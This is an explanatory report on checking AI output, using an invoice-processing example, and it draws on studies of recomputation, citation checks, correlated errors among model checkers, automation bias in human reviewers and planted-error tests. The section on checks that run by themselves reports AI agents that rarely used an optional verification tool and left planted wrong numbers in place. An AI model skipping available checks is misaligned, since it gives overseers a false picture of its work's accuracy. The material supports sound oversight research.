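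Software can also recompute figures, for example to check that the net amount and tax on an invoice add up to the total. Before today's language models existed, a program called statcheck did something similar for psychology papers. It recalculated about 250,000 published results from the statistics printed beside them and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026). Recalculation can't reveal that the assistant has read the wrong invoice, because the figures on that invoice also add up.

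In longer documents, each number may need its own calculation. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a tool for research papers written by AI agents. Whenever an agent types a result, it must also write a few lines of code that compute the result from the raw data. The tool reruns the code and compares its output with the number in the text. People who redid calculations by hand for a sample of numbers from such papers found 16 errors. Rerunning the agents' code exposed 14 of them. In the other two, the code calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. For example, one agent had counted 14 data series, although two were variants of others.

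Matching against records is less certain, because the record may be out of date or the software may pick the wrong one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied numbers in papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check that tested only whether a number appeared in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these. The invoice company would make the same mistake if it checked that an account number was in its supplier register but not that the account belonged to the supplier named on the invoice.

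Alfaqeeh and colleagues also built a stricter checker that uses the surrounding text to identify the right source. Human annotators agreed with it on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and the annotators could trace most of the rest to a proper source. A company that treated "not verified" as "false" would therefore discard more good numbers than bad ones, so a person should check those numbers instead.

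A citation needs one check that the source exists and another that it supports the claim. Looking up whether the source exists is fairly reliable, and it would have exposed the invented books in Deloitte's report. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires reading it. This second check should have caught the citation of the real article by Terry Carney, which would have passed the first.

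In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems do this reading. They inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One system always fetched the cited papers and compared them with the claims. It found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead in the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training had covered that literature better. Even with the sources at hand, it missed about half of the citation errors in each field.

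Having a second model read the whole output and report problems is the least certain check, but also the most flexible, because nobody has to list the possible errors in advance. The model may notice that a summary contradicts a table, even if no one wrote a rule for that. Results depend heavily on the model. Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 61% of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues had put into the astrophysics papers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Tools help too. With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors, and 91% when it could also run code.

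A company that uses a model to check outputs should read the model's comments and not rely on its overall grade. When Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in a paper so that they contradicted the rest of it, more than nine in ten AI reviews mentioned at least one of the wrong values, but the reviewers' scores fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100.

### Independent checks

Two checks are much more useful than one if they miss different errors. Statisticians call two events independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. A second model is an independent check on the invoice assistant if it catches the assistant's errors as often as comparable errors from other sources.

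Suppose that fixed rules catch half of the company's 200 wrong drafts, and a second model checks for the remaining 100. In a trial, this model caught 60% of the errors that staff had planted. (All these figures are invented.) If its misses are independent of the assistant's errors, it will catch 60 of the 100 wrong drafts and leave 40. If it tends to miss the kinds of errors the assistant makes, it might catch only 30 and leave 70. With the same software and the same trial result, the residual error rate would be 0.4% in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

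The company can find out which case applies by running the second model on drafts that the assistant actually got wrong, such as those the accountant identified during the silent trial. It should leave out drafts that the rules already catch, because the errors the rules miss look plausible and may also be harder for a model to detect.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the case in which two models judge the same statements. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false statements that each model accepts as true, and let *ρ* be the correlation between these mistakes, which is 0 if they are independent. The share of false statements that both models accept is then:

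*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false statements and their mistakes are independent, 4% of false statements get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate pair of models can therefore let through fewer false statements than a pair whose mistakes are less correlated.

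Gorbett and colleagues found similar results when they tested 15 publicly downloadable models, estimating from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of reading the internal activity, this share rose slightly.

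### Programs that fail together

Evidence on shared errors is older than language models. Engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and a computer take a majority vote of the results. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random ones.

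Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at the precision the programs used.

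The students had not copied from each other. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They warn that they studied only one small program, and that their result means voting may be less reliable than it would be if errors were independent, not that it is useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI agents instead of students. The agents' 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the programs used the wrong circle in a geometric test, even though models from different companies had written them in different programming languages.

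Voting still reduced failures: a single program failed on 387 cases on average, and a vote among three programs failed on 131. This improvement is less general than it sounds, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in a vote could usually outvote it. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, examined a wider range of tasks, with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, less than half of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the gain was below 30% of what was possible.

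### Shared mistakes among language models

Models also tend to make the same errors in tasks other than writing code, such as checking documents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even from different companies, which makes it harder for a buyer to find a checker that is both accurate and independent.

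Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A company that uses a second model to estimate its assistant's error rate may therefore get too low a figure.

The overlap can be stronger in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one.

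*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts this overlap into an equivalent number of independent voters. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*). The paper tested nine models from seven families, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391 on a reading task. That gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would have been right almost every time.

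Some of this overlap may come from the answer keys. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. Kohli's key was the majority opinion of 100 people, who were badly divided on some of the questions. Wrong keys can't easily explain the results in mathematics, where answers are less open to dispute. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. The overlap between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%, so a company that measures its checkers two at a time may underestimate how often all of them fail together.

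For the invoice company, the safest independent check uses different information, not just a different model. Two models reading the same blurred scan may both mistake a 3 for an 8, but the purchase order shows the agreed price regardless of the scan. A record isn't an independent check if it comes from the same source as the errors, for example if the assistant also entered the bank details in the supplier register.

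### One hundred planted errors

These studies mostly concern short answers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested how many errors models and commercial review tools catch in whole documents. Working with an AI model, Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to each system. The first set of errors was too easy, so Litvak made it harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, for example removing the sentence that explained how the authors had calculated their main measure.

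The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen and Hao (2026) got a similar result of 71.6% for the best system on errors in papers from eight fields.

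The jump from 71 to 93 is compatible with the finding that extra models add little, because Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it, whereas in a vote one correct judge is outvoted by eight mistaken ones. Even so, the systems were far from independent. If they had been, the chance of all eleven systems in Litvak's ranking missing a given error would be the product of their miss rates, about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

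Counting every report also lets in false positives (reports of errors that aren't errors), which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of its comments on things other than the planted errors were right. The systems that caught more errors also tended to comment more. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, and nobody knows whether they resemble the errors that researchers make by accident.

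A company that knows what a document must contain can catch some omissions with a format rule. For example, a clinic's software could reject any note without an entry for how long the symptoms have lasted. Such a rule catches only omissions that somebody has anticipated.

### Checks that run by themselves

A check only helps if someone runs it. KPMG told staff in its guidelines to verify their sources, but still published a report with dozens of faulty citations. Nguyen and Bagci tested whether AI agents also skip checks. They planted up to six wrong numbers in each of 24 draft papers, 138 in total. An agent running on the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each paper in response to an AI review.

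The researchers repeated this under seven arrangements. In one, the agent's instructions explained the checking tool and how to use it, but the agent had to start it. In three others, the software acted automatically. Depending on the arrangement, it sent the agent a message after each edit, refused any edit with a faulty number, or filled in the numbers itself from the agent's code. Another arrangement refused edits at random without checking anything, to test whether interruption alone made the agent more careful.

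| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Planted errors corrected (of 138) | Agent's steps per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 61 | 7.1 |
| Agent told about the tool | 2.96 | 67 | 6.6 |
| Random refusals | 2.71 | 73 | 16.5 |
| Audit by a larger model at the end | 0.12 | 135 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 137 | 8.7 |
| Automatic refusal of faulty edits | 0 | 138 | 19.9 |
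| Numbers filled in from code | 0 | 138 | 7.8 |

Telling the agent about the tool made almost no difference, but when the same check ran automatically, the agent removed every planted error. With automatic messages, it deleted one wrong number instead of correcting it. Refusing edits took more than twice as many steps as sending a message and left no fewer errors. The automatic checks worked even when the agent had instructions not to weaken the paper's main results.

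Other models responded differently to being told. A smaller model left about one in seven planted errors in place, and a larger one left none, though the researchers tested the larger one on only eight papers. They did not record whether either model used the tool. With automatic messages, neither model left any planted errors in place.

A company should expect worse results than these zeros, because Nguyen and Bagci built the tool they were testing, and every planted error concerned a number for which correct code already existed. The check would not have caught an error in the code itself. The comparison between telling the model to use the tool and running the tool automatically is more persuasive, because both arrangements used the same tool on the same papers. The invoice company should have its payment software compare each account number with the register, rather than rely on instructing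 the assistant to do so.

### False alarms and false assurance

One objection to automatic checks is that they waste staff time on false alarms and make people too confident in whatever passes. False alarms can far outnumber the errors caught. Suppose the second model at the invoice company wrongly flags 5% (another invented figure) of the 9,800 correct drafts. It would raise 490 false alarms a month, alongside the 30 to 60 errors it catches. Staff who find that about nine in ten warnings are mistaken will soon stop reading them. False positives and trivial remarks were also the most common complaints from users of the review system that Nguyen and Hao studied.

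Fixed procedures are not immune. On the numbers that people had checked by hand, PaperAnchor's recalculation caught 14 of 16 errors but also flagged 27 correct numbers. An audit by a large model, set to report only what it thought more likely wrong than right, caught nine errors and raised three false alarms. With a lower threshold for the audit, the two methods together caught all 16 errors and flagged 31 correct numbers. (Nguyen and Bagci had chosen the hand-checked numbers partly because a checker had flagged them, so these counts don't give the rate of false alarms in ordinary use.)

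False alarms disrupt work less when somebody can dismiss them quickly. The warning "This draft may contain an error" sends a clerk back to the whole invoice, but a clerk can resolve "The account ends in 4471, but the register has 4417" in a few seconds. The company can also set different thresholds for different errors, accepting many false alarms about changed bank details but few about payment dates.

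False assurance is the more serious problem, because it produces no complaints. Two models may agree only because they share a mistake, and a green tick may only mean that a number has the right format. Sometimes the check has not run at all. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) asks separately whether the check ran properly on the right version of the output and whether it can tell good output from bad. Early versions of PaperAnchor failed on the first question. The check stopped without a warning when it took too long, and it never started when the agent edited a paper by an unexpected route. Both failures looked the same as a pass.

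Leaving out the checks would not solve this, because the company would then have 200 wrong drafts to find instead of 40 or 70. It can record what each check examined, so that a clerk sees "account matches register" instead of "verified". It can also hold any draft for which a check returns no result. To test the checks, it can regularly put drafts with known errors through the live system, with payment blocked, and count how many are marked correct. This only tests for errors that somebody has thought to plant, so a person also has to examine a random sample of the drafts that passed.

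## Human reviewers and the errors they miss

Fixed rules and a second model would still leave the invoice company with 40 to 70 wrong drafts a month. Most organisations rely on people to find such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74% of 86 AI systems in use depended mainly on human evaluation.

Planners often have to guess how well human reviewers will perform. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on food benefit payments in the United States. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags, after five minutes' work on each. The researchers also tried other values but did not measure the true one.

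### What a reviewer has to do

The argument for a human reviewer has five premises. The person

1. sees the output that contains the error,
2. can tell that it is wrong,
3. has time to look,
4. judges independently of the machine, and
5. has the authority to reject it.

A reviewer can miss many errors even if each of the five premises usually holds. Suppose each premise holds for 90% of the wrong drafts that meet the earlier ones. The reviewer then stops 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of the wrong drafts, so 29 out of 70 still get through.

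### Seeing an error and recognising it

Some reviewers never see most of the output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who steps in only for exceptions. A clerk who handles only flagged invoices can't catch an incorrect draft that wasn't flagged.

Approving every output doesn't fully solve this, because the error may be in a step that the final answer does not show. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, most of them by Microsoft researchers, of people checking an agent that browses the web. The agent lists its steps and takes screenshots as it works. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

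In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three got the right answer. Several participants had looked mainly at the final answer, and many found the list of steps too long and repetitive to follow.

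In the second study, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's procedure looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process". But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly. A clerk, for example, can follow the right payment procedure and still copy the wrong number.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied how people fail to recognise errors. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each use an AI agent to write code for six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a requirement but passed the automatic tests. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

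Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results. In 65 cases they went beyond the compulsory tests, but in 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed the other two of the 28 without a task-specific check.

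One task shows why generic checks fail. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Participants seldom realised that they might have missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company therefore can't rely on reviewers to report when a task is beyond their ability. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people.

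### Time, fatigue and rare errors

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. The difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped, because fixing a defect also takes time. But a clerk with a few seconds per invoice has little chance of making a targeted check.

Reviewers also tire. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) lists fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads as causes of declining vigilance. Breaks and shorter shifts can help with fatigue, but even a rested person misses more errors when errors are rare, because people become more inclined to judge an item correct when nearly all of them are. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it among radiologists and airport baggage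 screeners.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, measured the effect in people who classify images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. They first reanalysed an experiment with students. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average.

Asking more people did not help. Let *p* be the chance that one person recognises a cancerous cell. If three people judge independently, the chance that at least two are right is:

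*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three reviewers judge independently and each is right with probability 0.8, their majority is right with probability 0.90, so voting helps. When that individual probability is 0.49, the majority is right slightly less often than a single reviewer, so voting makes things worse. In the students' data, majorities of seven missed more cancerous cells than individuals did.

The team then ran a field experiment, published in March 2026, with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled. A third of the images users saw had known answers, and the app told users whether they had judged these correctly. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of these feedback images for some users and 50% for others. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

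When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When 50% did, individuals missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. The feedback may not be the only reason, since these users also saw more cancerous cells overall (30% of all images instead of 20%).

Epping and colleagues also corrected the answers afterwards. In the condition with 20%, pooling nine yes-or-no answers per image still missed 28% of cancerous cells. Pooled probabilities contained more information, but they were too low. For example, after an initial correction of each person's answers, about three quarters of the images with a pooled probability between 29% and 43% were in fact cancerous. The researchers adjusted each pooled probability *p* to a new value *f* with the formula:

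ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*

They chose *α* and *β* to fit the images with known answers. If both were 1, for instance, a pooled probability of 35% would become 59%, so the image would count as cancerous. With the adjustment, the group missed only about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of healthy ones. When they corrected each person's answers but not the pooled result, the group missed more than half of the cancerous cells.

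These participants were labelling images, not checking an AI system's work, and the cells they looked for were far more common than errors at the invoice company. There, 40 to 70 drafts in 10,000 are wrong, or about one in every 140 to 250. The experiment doesn't establish a miss rate for such rare errors, but it gives the company little reason to expect a low one.

Reviewers also have less incentive to look for errors when errors are rare. A clerk who approved every draft unread would be right more than 99% of the time, and a manager could hardly tell this clerk from a careful one. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that as AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to check its output may become harder and more expensive.

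### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Fatigue and the prevalence effect also make reviewers miss errors, but a company can test for each separately. If reviewers find more errors when the AI's suggestion is hidden, automation bias is the likely cause. If they miss more towards the end of a shift, that suggests fatigue. If they catch a larger share of wrong drafts when wrong drafts become more common, that suggests the prevalence effect.

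The best-known measurement of automation bias is a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing what they believed was an AI system's rating. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
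|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the harm in a clinic should be smaller than these figures imply. The researchers invented the suggestions, made them wrong far more often than those of real systems, and used readings that had no consequences for patients. They also compared results after wrong suggestions with results after correct ones, which may have helped, rather than with the results of radiologists working alone.

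Reviewers can also take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large number of AI errors. But it compared the readers with themselves working unaided, so the absence of a prompt seems to have made them worse at finding these cancers.

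Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in summer 2025 by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

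These physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole difference arose in the three cases with wrong advice, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so some of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice.

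Reviewers also defer to humans in this way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. Giving a reviewer a colleague's draft instead of an AI's would therefore not make the reviewer independent.

### Authority and responsibility

Being free to reject the AI's answer did not ensure that participants in these studies did so. The options reviewers have can also matter. When the Microsoft team's agent asked for permission to act, participants could only accept or reject the action, but some wanted to propose an alternative.

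Reviewers may also use their authority less if they regard the work as somebody else's responsibility. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this with the consulting firm BCG in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. They surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said that their organisation listed AI agents on an organisation chart or something similar. In the experiment, which 813 of these managers completed properly, they had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. Some managers were told that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool, some that an AI employee called "ALEX-3" had written them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. Managers in the same field were given the same documents.

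The description had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome in the full sample, but it did have an effect among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. Wiles and colleagues scored reviews as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of reported errors that were real and recall *R* is the share of real errors reported. These managers' average score was 0.44 when the author was described as an AI tool and about 0.07 lower, a drop of 16%, when it was described as an AI employee. Their requests for a second review rose from 50% to about 72%, even though unnecessary requests cost them money. They also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

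Public accounts report this differently. Krass's MIT article, *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, gives the figure as 16% and says the overall differences were insignificant. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* says that managers found 18% fewer errors and does not mention the subgroup. BCG may have used a different measure or a later version of the paper, since HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* refers to a July 2026 version.

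The subgroup result needs confirmation. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to the subgroup, only about 60 managers in it received each description. Bedard (2026) registered the experiment in advance as *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, but the detailed analysis plan is not public, so outsiders can't check whether the team had planned this comparison. Two other results support the researchers' finding. They saw no similar pattern when they divided managers by AI use, industry or company size, and the description "human employee" did not lower review quality. A company loses little by avoiding the label "AI employee", but the evidence doesn't show that the label harms review everywhere.

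### The case for human review

Reviewers can be useful even when they are unreliable. In the programming study, checking the code reduced the number of silent defects from 71 to 43. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on AI in infectious disease medicine, describes an older example from ordinary medical practice. Clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in about a quarter of cases, so they caught about three quarters of these errors, though about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary medication.

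People also know things that no automatic check can look up. In the aquarium task, ticket prices varied by day, and one participant wanted to calculate with the average price, another with the highest and a third with the weekend price. Only the family could decide which was right. A clerk may know that a supplier has just been sold or that a manager has cancelled an order by telephone.

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together is a Swedish trial of breast screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common, which suggests that the radiologists with AI support did not miss a greater number of dangerous tumours. However, the trial compared them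 with radiologists working without AI, rather than with AI alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

Evidence from everyday work also suggests that physicians do not always copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's help with those of physicians who had not, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians would have noticed a wrong statement.

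Human review can still do more harm than good if reviewers change correct outputs. A clerk who corrects half of the 70 wrong drafts but introduces a mistake into 0.5% of the 9,930 correct ones would remove 35 errors and add about 50. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez cites, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians must have departed from good advice or failed to obtain it, though the trial did not establish which. The case for review is therefore strongest when reviewers can check an output against reliable evidence, and weaker when they have only their own opinion to rely on.

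### Remedies

**Judging first.** If reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer, it can't bias their first decision. For example, a clerk could type the account number from an invoice before seeing the AI's draft, and software could compare the two. The reasoning is sound, but there is little direct evidence that the method works. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again, and their accuracy improved. Because all of them judged first, the result doesn't show that the order helped. Reviewers may also give up a correct first answer once they see the AI's. The method repeats part of the work, so it makes most sense for entries where a mistake would do serious harm, such as new bank details.

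**Better displays of evidence.** The Microsoft team's third study tested a new interface that listed what a correct answer required, which assumptions the agent had made and where the evidence was. Each participant judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
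|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped participants find errors faster, but not more errors. The small gain in accuracy came from accepting two more correct answers. Participants also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, perhaps because of the green ticks beside the requirements. The study had only 12 participants, so it can't rule out a modest improvement. A company testing a new display should measure how many errors staff find, rather than ask how confident they feel.

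Displays can work better when they direct reviewers to something they can check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a court to rule against a defendant who had not responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their review time by more than a quarter. For financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends showing the value beside the exact words and place on the page the system took it from. A clerk can then compare the value with its source without searching the whole invoice.

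**Warnings about particular outputs.** Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about ChatGPT's accuracy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained to use AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Those shown the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

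The trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the lights. The lights also gave physicians new information about each case, not just a reminder to be careful, because they were based on the average judgment of three other AI models. They might work less well on natural errors than on planted ones, since models often make the same mistakes. A green light on a shared mistake could even make physicians trust it more.

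In the programming study, participants resolved 28% of the silent defects before seeing their results from the first three tasks, and 51% afterwards. They did not check more often, but they recognised the defect more often when they checked. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A single visible failure seems to have had a brief effect at most. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people.

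**Planted errors.** The company can regularly test its clerks with planted errors, as it tests its software checks, and tell them soon afterwards which ones they caught. The results also let managers see who reviews carefully. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* suggests recording four outcomes: an error the reviewer corrects, an error the reviewer accepts, a correct output the reviewer changes needlessly, and a doubtful case that goes to someone else. Planted errors can supply the first two, but the company also needs drafts verified as correct to count needless changes.

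Suppose clerks catch 30 of 50 planted errors. Their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, they will miss about 28 of the 70 wrong drafts, with a plausible range of 18 to 38. As with the second model, the planted errors should be mistakes the assistant made in the silent trial.

Planting errors might also counter the prevalence effect, as the balanced feedback did in the DiagnosUs experiment, but probably not in a queue of 10,000 drafts. Fifty planted errors would raise the share of wrong drafts only from 0.7% to 1.2%, and reaching 20% would take about 2,400. Planting errors is more promising in the queue of drafts flagged by the second model, which contains 30 to 60 real errors and 490 false alarms. Roughly 60 to 90 planted errors would bring the share of wrong drafts in that queue to 20%. Clerks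 would probably question more correct drafts as a result, which is acceptable if they can settle each doubt by checking the supplier register.

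## Deciding how much output to check

Spending five minutes checking each of the 10,000 drafts would take the invoice company's clerks 833 hours a month, the work of about five full-time employees. Few companies would pay for that when 98% of the drafts are right. Without a common rule, workers decide for themselves what to skip. *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* (Lockey and Gillespie, 2025) reports that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it.

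Selective review replaces these private decisions with a rule. The system gives each output a confidence score, and people check only the outputs that score below a threshold. This can save a lot of work, but only if low-scoring outputs are the most likely to be wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the system is right, so that about 90% of outputs with a score of 90% are correct. Scores discriminate well if correct outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones.

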